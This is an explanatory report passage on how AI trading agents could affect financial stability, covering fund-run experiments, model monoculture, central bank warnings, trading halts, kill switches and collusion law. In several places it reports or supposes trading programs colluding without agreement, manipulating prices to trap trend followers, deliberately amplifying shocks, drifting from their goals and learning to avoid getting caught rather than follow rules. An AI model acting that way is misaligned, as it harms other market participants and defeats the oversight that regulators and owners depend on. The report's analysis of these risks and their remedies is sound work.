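Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared language models directly with Q-learning programs. Each agent decides only whether to take its money out of a mutual fund now or wait, so the experiment concerns runs, not arbitrage. The agents don't trade with each other, and there is no market price or mismatch to profit from.

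An early draft, *Ex Machina* (2025), gives the rules. The fund has N investors with one share each. An investor who redeems receives R₁ for certain. To pay for this, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, which costs it (1 + λ)R₁, where λ measures how hard the assets are to sell. If n investors redeem, each of the others later receives

R₁R₂ × (N − n(1 + λ))/(N − n).

R₂ is the return on the fund's investments. On average it equals Rθ, where R is a constant and θ is the strength of the economy, between 0 and 1.

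Suppose there are 100 investors, of whom 41 can redeem early, R₁ is $1, R is 2 and λ is 0.5. If 40 redeem, the fund sells $60 of assets to pay them $40, which leaves $40 of assets for the other 60 investors to share. The table shows what one more investor can expect from waiting instead of taking $1 now.

| Strength of the economy, θ | If nobody else redeems | If the other 40 redeem | Best choice |
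|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $0.80 | $0.53 | Redeem |
| 0.6 | $1.20 | $0.80 | Do what the others do |
| 0.8 | $1.60 | $1.07 | Wait |

Each investor should redeem if θ is below 0.5, whatever the others do, and wait if it is above 0.75. Between those values there are two equilibria. Either everyone waits, or everyone redeems in a run that leaves them worse off.

When the fund's investments could default, the Q-learning programs all redeemed, even when the economy was strong enough that waiting was clearly better. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the fund's bonds pay $2 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth $1.60 on average. A program with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate by a tenth after each default, so five defaults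 in a row reduce it from $1.60 to about 94 cents. The program then takes the certain dollar and never corrects its estimate, like Dou and colleagues' speculators after bad luck. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but such runs are bound to occur in long training.

Caution raised the speculators' profits, but in the draft it made all the programs poorer. The programs were far less likely to run on the fund when it held shares instead of risky bonds, even when the economy was equally strong.

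The language models did not learn from repeated payoffs, so the risk of default had no such effect on them. They never redeemed when the economy was strong. They had trouble in the middle range of economic conditions, where identical agents with identical instructions made different choices. Anand and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning and found that some expected the others to redeem and some expected them to wait. Economic theory allows both outcomes in that range, and nothing in the prompt favoured either. As the economy improved, more of the agents expected the others to stay.

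Such a split can be harmless or costly. In the example with θ at 0.6, waiting is better as long as fewer than 25 of the other 40 redeem. If 20 do, those who wait get $1.05, and if 30 do, they get $0.94. The agents' instructions don't determine how many redeem.

Giving each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy was one remedy that worked only for the language models. Their beliefs became more alike, and they took the same action. Q-learning programs did not respond to this information because their choices depended on past payoffs. In the draft, language models also did better when the fund's assets were easy to sell, and they rarely redeemed early unless that was efficient.

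The results are indirectly relevant to arbitrage because, in Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients withdraw money from arbitrageurs after a loss. A Q-learning program choosing funds for a client might abandon a sound arbitrage fund after a run of bad luck and never return. A language model would be less likely to do this, but its owner could not easily predict what it would do in a crisis.

### When agents share a model

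Many agents can run on the same few models, which economists call a monoculture. Agents that share a model may all misjudge an asset in the same direction. If their errors were independent, some agents would buy too much and others too little, and the errors would partly cancel.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. Seven models responded to 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers set aside the part of each response that would correct the gap and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more alike this remainder tended to be.

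If single models' errors have a variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ, the average error of N models has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Only the second term shrinks as models are added. Kohli takes ρ to be 0.48, based on this study. Suppose agents that all use one model would typically push a price $1 away from value, and the same money is then split equally among several models.

| Number of models | Typical error if models err independently | Typical error if ρ is 0.48 |
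|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 71¢ | 86¢ |
| 7 | 38¢ | 74¢ |
| 100 | 10¢ | 70¢ |

Using more models therefore helps much less than one would hope. This calculation covers only the first push on the price. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, add what happens if the push then feeds on itself. They define a coupling

r = φρβ/λ′.

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, and β is how strongly price feeds back into value. For example, a fall in a company's share price might raise its borrowing costs and so reduce its value. Meng and Chen define the effective price impact, λ′, as λ + φρβ/N, where λ is the ordinary price impact and N is now the number of investors.

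The multiplier is 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.5, a $1 fall causes further falls of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, for a total of $2. If r is 0.8, the further falls are 80 cents, 64 cents and so on, for a total of $5. As r approaches 1, the total grows without limit. If β is zero, the multiplier is 1 however similar the signals are. Shared errors still make prices more volatile, but a fall doesn't cause further falls.

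Meng and Chen's rough estimate of r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. They base their φ of 0.70 on how similar the reported holdings of large American investors have become, but holdings can converge for reasons other than AI. They estimate β from how slowly the gap between price and value closes, but the gap could also close slowly because clients withdraw money from arbitrageurs after losses, as Shleifer and Vishny describe.

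In Meng and Chen's formula, a larger price impact makes the multiplier smaller. This is puzzling, because in the margin spirals of 1998 and 2007, forced sales did more damage when each sale moved the price further. Meng and Chen also sometimes call λ′, their term for price impact, market depth, which normally means the opposite. The formula is therefore better for showing how adoption, similarity and feedback multiply one another than for predicting what happens when liquidity dries up.

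### Shared views and shared rules

Meng and Chen's model has one risky asset, so a pessimistic AI can only sell the market. Kohli's simulation has 20 shares, which changes the result. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of every share, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Prices otherwise follow patterns drawn from American share returns between 1990 and 2022.

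Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents amount to. Let H be the sum of the squares of the model providers' market shares, and h the part of an agent's view that is specific to its client. For a large number of clients, the effective number is

1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

With one provider holding about four-fifths of the market, H is 0.66. If h is 0.4 and ρ is 0.48, the result is about 2.0, whether the agents serve a thousand clients or ten million. Even with countless small providers, it would be only 3.5.

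In Kohli's simulation, crashes got worse as agents managed more of the market, but not as more of the agents used the same provider. Kohli measured the fall in the whole market that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. It grew from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 2.16% when they managed 15%. When agents held strong views and managed 5% of the market, the fall was 1.44% if they all used one provider and 2.05% if their views were independent.

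An agent that sells one share usually puts the money into another, so when agents share the same views, some shares rise and others fall while the market as a whole stays about where it was. The risk check instead makes an agent sell across all its holdings. In one version, the agent cuts its holdings in proportion when volatility exceeds a target, so if volatility reaches twice the target, it sells half of everything. In another, it halves its holdings after a 15% loss. Agents built on different models measure the same volatility, so they sell at the same time, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

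Concentrated views even slightly reduced the price falls caused by this selling, because Kohli assumes that price impact grows with the square root of the order. Suppose agents' views have already led to net purchases of 100 units in one share and net sales of 100 in another, and the risk check then makes them sell 20 units of each. These sales lower the first share's price by √100 − √80, or about 1.06, and the second's by √120 − √100, or about 0.95. If the agents' views had cancelled out, the same sales would have lowered each price by √20, or about 4.5. When Kohli made price impact proportional to order size, the benefit of concentration largely disappeared. The finding that concentration reduces crashes therefore depends on the square-root rule, but Kohli found no sign under either rule that concentration makes them worse.

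How the agents traded mattered more. They checked risk every day, traded at once and became more active after big price moves. They caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Combining varied risk-check settings, trades spread over time and a limit on total selling reduced the falls by 63%, but using more providers made no difference.

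Concentration did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. Concentration also led to crowding in individual shares. When bad information reached every provider at once, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers.

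Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents would have deepened the fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points but made the much slower fall of 2008 slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The model assumes that the effect of a trade fades by about 5% a day, and it does not include arbitrageurs who step in when forced sales make shares cheap. A market with well-funded arbitrageurs might therefore recover faster.

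### From similar models to similar trades

Monoculture is dangerous only if agents that share a model also trade alike, and they often won't. Lopez-Lira ran value investors and trend followers on the same model. When the price was above value, the value investors mostly sold, while the trend followers paid more attention to the recent trend. Anand and colleagues' agents disagreed even with the same model and prompt. Clients also have different savings, taxes and plans. If four-fifths of each agent's view reflected its own client instead of two-fifths, Kohli's effective number of investors would rise from 2.0 to about 6.1.

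Agents can also trade alike without sharing a model if their models make similar errors, as the seven in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* did, or if they use the same risk checks, as in Kohli's simulation. Counting model providers would not reveal either similarity.

Arbitrage limits how far a monoculture can go, because every trade needs someone on the other side. In the two-venue example, an agent that buys in A and sells in B earns its profit from whoever sold at $100 or bought at $101, so two identical agents on opposite sides of the mismatch can't both profit. If all agents had the same model, information and purpose, they would all want to sell an overpriced asset and none would buy it. The price would drop with little or no trading, which may be what happened in the DeepSeek markets. To trade on a large scale, agents need other traders with different beliefs or needs,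 such as a client who has to raise cash today.

Copies of one agent are therefore most likely to meet as rivals on the same side of a trade. Four such rivals leave 20 cents of the $1 gap if they allow for one another's trades, but push the price $1 too far if each trades as if alone. A language model could in principle work out that other copies of itself have seen the same gap, and so trade less itself. To do so, it would have to know roughly how many copies there were, information that Stein's arbitrageurs lacked.

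None of these experiments tested this, because none gave the agents two assets with linked prices to trade against each other. Lopez-Lira's software can already run markets in several related shares, so researchers could run it with different numbers of copies of an agent, tell some of them how many copies there are, and see which groups overshoot.

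## How far AI agents trade now, and the brakes on machine trading

Most trading firms still do not let language-model agents make the final decision, although researchers can fill simulated markets with them. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and that 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents.

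| What the firm's agents can do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little supervision | 2% |

The figures in the table cover every use of agents, most often office work and writing code. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to within a year. A firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms.

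Fixed-rule programs have traded on a large scale for two decades, and firms don't have to count them as agents, so this doesn't mean that people do most of the trading. The survey also covers only regulated British firms, so it misses most of the blockchain bots described earlier.

Some of the largest firms are just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but their employers' rules support that view.

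AI can still influence trades that aren't made by AI agents. Firms may use it to look for trading signals, which they then build into simpler programs. They also depend on the same suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey rated most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore affect many firms, even if none of them used trading agents.

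### What central bankers expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, considered AI agents in that November's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee believes the most important financial functions still make limited use of them. But it warned that many agents reacting to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than firms and regulators could respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Bank's earlier paper on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, had recommended that banks and insurers each manage the risks of using AI in their core decisions. Checks within each firm are unlikely to catch a problem that appears only when many sound programs act together.

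Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, took a similar position in June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drift from the ones they were given. She therefore wants regulators to ask whether each firm uses agents competently, and also whether the whole system can observe and contain what agents do.

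Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the committee, had given a more detailed account two years earlier. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes two hypothetical trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades on any difference from the price, while "Flo" predicts what other traders will do.

Val makes prices more accurate in normal times, so money flows to it and human traders leave. As more money follows the same strategy, profits shrink and firms borrow more to maintain them. The market then depends on a few similar programs that may fail together when conditions change. Hall compared this with the years before Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. He also worried that a tiny change in prices might flip a neural network's decision from "buy" to "strong sell". In one experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly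 for people to notice, and an image-recognition network confidently classified it as a gibbon.

Flo might be worse, because it could learn that unstable markets are profitable and start to amplify shocks deliberately. No one could detect this on an ordinary day. The planning programs that Dou and his co-authors later simulated behaved similarly, pushing prices up so that trend followers would buy.

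Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said his expectation that programs would trade more alike was an intuition. He accepted that programs with different data and time horizons might be as varied as people. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The later warning is compatible with his earlier statement because it was about what might happen, not about current risk.

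In 2024, the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued that AI will calm small shocks and worsen large ones. After a small fall, a program that predicts others will stay in the market does best by buying. After a large fall, it may predict that others will sell, in which case it does best by selling before them. Suppose that programs halve any fall of less than 5% and make any larger fall 50% bigger. A 2% fall becomes 1%, while a 6% fall becomes 9%. Someone who measured only everyday volatility would mostly see the smaller falls, and would think the programs had made the market safer.

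The argument is plausible, but it doesn't depend on AI. In Thurner and colleagues' simulation, leveraged funds with fixed rules produced the same pattern because they bought when prices fell until lenders forced them to sell. AI would speed this up. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks prepare emergency lending that starts automatically, since officials might not have time to meet.

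### Project Logos

Central banks have started to test these predictions. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what AI would do. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected the charge and said it would test for herding that could amplify sell-offs.

The main test is a simulation run with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes simulated portfolio managers that divide money between assets, some of them language-model agents and others following fixed rules. The researchers hope that putting both kinds under the same conditions will show how the language models interpret information, respond to constraints and come to make similar decisions. An accompanying BIS poster, also titled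 *Project Logos*, adds the aims of seeing whether the agents amplify stress and testing ways to change their behaviour.

According to the poster, the project will produce a working prototype and a report. In June 2026 BIS listed it as ongoing, with no results, and in late November Business Quarter still described it as work in progress. The results should help settle whether language-model managers herd more than rule-based ones. They may be less informative about arbitrage, because dividing money between assets differs from racing other programs to close a price gap.

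### Trading halts

Exchanges already have several brakes on machine trading, and regulators have proposed others. The two-venue example gives two cases to test them against. With five blind traders, who each trade as if alone, a $1 gap changes sign and grows by half every round. A cartel of two leaves 50 cents of the gap open and earns $12.50.

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Presidential Task Force on the 1987 crash recommended them. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges added halts for single shares in 2010, after the Flash Crash. In 2013 these were replaced by a rule that blocks trades more than a set percentage above or below the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies the limit is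 5%. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

A pause gives people time to check whether a program has gone wrong, and buyers time to arrive. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough for the futures price to steady. The next table shows how late a halt would come for the five blind traders.

| Round | Price in A | Price in B | Traders' total losses so far |
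|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100.00 | $101.00 | 0 |
| 1 | $101.25 | $99.75 | $188 |
| 2 | $99.38 | $101.63 | $609 |
| 3 | $102.19 | $98.81 | $1,559 |
| 4 | $97.97 | $103.03 | $3,694 |
| 5 | $104.30 | $96.70 | $8,500 |

Neither venue's price moves 5% from its starting level until the sixth round. The halt then stops the swings from growing, but they resume afterwards unless somebody has used the pause to switch off the programs or correct the prices. Four blind traders would never trigger a halt, because their swings don't grow. The cartel wouldn't trigger one either, because it moves each price by only 25 cents.

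Halts can also cause the selling they are meant to stop. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier than they otherwise would, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor has to sell 200 units today and each unit sold lowers the price by one cent. Selling 100 now and 100 later, after the price has recovered, costs $100 each time. Selling all 200 at once lowers the price by $2 and costs $400. But if a halt comes before the second sale, the investor is stuck with 100 units and expects to lose $500 on them. If p is the chance of a halt, the expected cost of waiting is

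100 + 100(1 − p) + 500p = 200 + 400p.

The investor should sell everything immediately if p is above one half. This doubles the initial fall in the price, so other investors will think a halt is more likely and may also rush to sell. A program that calculates p from the latest prices can detect that it has passed one half sooner than a person would.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the index fell by 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rule that day, after less than a week in force.

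The two Chinese thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had a strong reason to do so quickly, before the second. The American thresholds are further apart. They halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time trading resumed without prices falling to the next threshold. Neither case shows how prices would have moved without a halt, so the evidence is weaker than the theory, but the Chinese case shows how badly closely spaced thresholds can work.

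### When a halt stops arbitrage

On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The Dow lost more than 1,000 points within minutes, and many shares in New York opened late. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission later counted 1,278 trading halts under the single-share rules that day, across 471 funds and shares.

Exchange-traded funds were hit especially hard. Some traded at 20% or more below the previous day's price, although the shares they held had fallen by much less. Normally arbitrageurs would have bought the funds and sold the shares. But they couldn't calculate what a fund was worth while some of its shares had no current price, and they couldn't sell shares whose trading had stopped. If they bought a fund anyway, a halt might prevent them from selling it. So the halts, which protected the prices of individual securities, also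 made it harder for arbitrageurs to correct the prices of others.

The earlier example of an investor who sells 600 units in venue A shows this effect. If the exchange halts trading in B, arbitrageurs can't sell there, so the price in A falls by $6 instead of $3. Owners in B avoid a 3% loss, but the loss in A doubles. If both venues halt trading together, neither price falls further, but nobody can sell.

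Coordinated halts therefore avoid some of the problems of 24 August 2015. They are harder to arrange when linked assets trade in different countries, and almost impossible when one trades on a blockchain.

### Switching off one firm

A kill switch cancels a firm's standing orders and blocks new ones. A person may press it, or it may operate automatically when losses or positions exceed a limit. The American broker Knight Capital needed one on 1 August 2012, when its incorrectly installed software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. American rules already required brokers to have risk controls on their market access, and European rules have required trading firms to have a kill function since 2018.

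A kill switch can take effect much sooner than a halt. Suppose each of the five blind traders has to stop after losing $100. Each loses $37.50 in the first round and $84.38 in the second, so all five stop after the second round and the gap stops growing. But by then the gap is $2.25, more than twice what it was at the start, and no traders are left to close it.

The outcome is better if the firms have different loss limits. If three traders stop after the second round and two carry on, those two close the gap exactly in the third. This fits Kohli's simulation, in which varied risk settings reduced the damage from simultaneous selling. Regulators who require a loss limit should probably not require the same one for every firm.

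A loss limit won't stop the cartel, because the cartel makes money. A person could still switch it off, but would first have to notice that its members were trading too little. Switching them off would also widen the gap from 50 cents to $1.

Hall argued that trading programs need both internal loss limits and a human with a kill switch, because no amount of training makes a neural network fully predictable. Breeden raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a collapse. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

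A switch that stopped all AI trading would be much riskier than one that stopped a single firm. If market makers used AI, the switch would remove their standing offers to buy just when sellers needed them. Market makers' offers disappeared in a similar way during the Flash Crash. Arbitrageurs that had completed only half of a trade would be stuck with that half, unable to complete the other. Exchanges would also need to know which orders came from AI.

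### Auctions instead of races

A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at one price. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed it to end the race to trade at out-of-date prices. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster than a rival gains almost nothing, because their orders usually reach the same auction. Market makers also have time to change an old offer before anybody can take it, so they can quote narrower spreads.

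With blind traders, though, an auction makes prices overshoot again, because all their orders arrive at once. Price limits prevent this, as they would in an ordinary order book. Each blind trader expects to pay $100.25 in A and receive $100.75 in B. If five of them refuse anything worse, they ask for 125 units in total, but the auctions can fill only 25 at those prices, which leaves half the gap. Each further pair of auctions halves the remaining gap, however many blind traders there are.

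An auction does not change the cartel's orders, and it might even make it easier for members to monitor each other, because everyone sees the same price at the same moment. The price-trigger programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments needed that information.

Most of the case for frequent auctions rests on theory, simulations such as Wah and Wellman's, and estimates of what speed races cost. Taiwan's stock exchange ran its whole trading day as a series of auctions until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Auctions can also leave an arbitrageur with only half of a trade completed if one venue holds auctions while another trades continuously, or if their auctions happen at different times.

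### Giving agents a public objective

All the brakes so far stop or slow trading, so they can't help when traders correct too little of a mismatch. Breeden suggested giving trading agents public objectives as well as private ones. Hall had earlier proposed that firms train programs to respect the regulators' rule book, as the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow a written "constitution".

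In the running example, a public objective could be a penalty for leaving prices apart. Suppose the cartel's programs subtract k times the square of the remaining gap from their joint profit. They then maximise

Q(g − 2LQ) − k(g − 2LQ)²,

which leaves a gap of g/(2 + 4Lk). With no penalty this is half the original gap, as before. The last column of the table shows what happens if three blind traders apply the same penalty, each still believing that it is alone.

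| Penalty, k | Gap the cartel leaves | Cartel's profit before the penalty | Gap that three blind traders leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50¢ | $12.50 | −50¢ |
| 50 | 25¢ | $9.38 | −$1.25 |
| 150 | 12.5¢ | $5.47 | −$1.63 |

The penalty makes the cartel trade more, which is good for the market, but it also makes the blind traders trade more. With k at 50, each overshoot is a quarter larger than the last, whereas prices would settle without the penalty. A penalty for collusion can therefore destabilise a stable market if the programs don't allow for one another.

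The choice of objective matters just as much. A price gap between two venues is easy to measure, but nobody can measure the gap between a price and fundamental value in the same way. If regulators rewarded low volatility instead, they might reward collusion, since Dou and colleagues' reactive programs colluded and would still have done well on that test.

Firms would also have a reason to cheat. In the example, the cartel gives up a quarter of its profit when k is 50, so a firm that secretly removed the penalty would earn more. Even an honest firm might not be able to make the objective last. Hall warned that neural networks that keep learning can overwrite what they learned earlier, so managers would have to keep reinforcing the rules. He also wanted tests of whether a program had learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught.

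No exchange has shown that a public objective works in a real market. For now it is an idea to test in experiments such as Project Logos. A useful first experiment would vary both the penalty and the number of agents.

### Collusion without an agreement

The law is the other possible remedy for a cartel, but it is poorly suited to coordination that programs learn. American competition law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and firms do not make an agreement merely by watching each other's prices and responding in similar ways. European law also covers looser forms of coordination, but still requires some contact between the firms. Dou and colleagues' programs exchanged no messages, and their owners might not have known what the programs had learned.

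Manipulation law often depends on intent. In the United States, spoofing means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. Intent is hard to attribute to a Q-learning program, which repeats whatever has raised its estimates of future reward. Prosecutors could look at its builders' intent, but they may have asked it only to make a profit.

European and British rules on market abuse are broader. They can apply to trading that gives misleading signals or holds a price at an artificial level, even without proof of intent. They would better fit the planning programs that drove a price up and sold to trend followers, but would be much harder to use against a program that merely held back, because no general rule obliges a speculator to correct a price.

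Hall argued that existing rules already make managers responsible for their programs, including any harm that results from choosing a complex program over a simple one. On this view, managers can't blame the machine. But the argument doesn't settle what counts as a breach, so a manager could be fully responsible for a program whose conduct was lawful. Breeden was less sure that current rules are enough, because regulators didn't write them with autonomous agents in mind and people can't realistically supervise every action.

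There is a reasonable case for leaving collusion law alone. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order firms to ignore how their rivals will respond. The evidence would also be ambiguous. If 50 cents of the $1 gap remained open, two programs might have colluded, or the gap might cost $12.50 to find and exploit, so that only one arbitrageur could afford to enter. That arbitrageur would also leave exactly 50 cents open, and would only break even. Penalising it would drive it out, and the gap would return to $1. Nobody has yet shown that learning programs collude in a real asset market, so a new offence might do more harm than the conduct it targeted.

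In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington replied to a similar objection about product prices. He argued that a court can't observe a manager's thoughts, but it can examine a program and test how it responds to a rival. He proposed prohibiting programs whose rules reward cooperation and punish competition, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. Investigators could test trading programs as Dou and colleagues did, by making one program trade more and watching whether the other retaliated.

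Such a test would catch programs that use price triggers but miss those that trade too little because of past bad luck, since these don't retaliate. A rule broad enough to cover them as well would make it an offence to use a program that learns badly.
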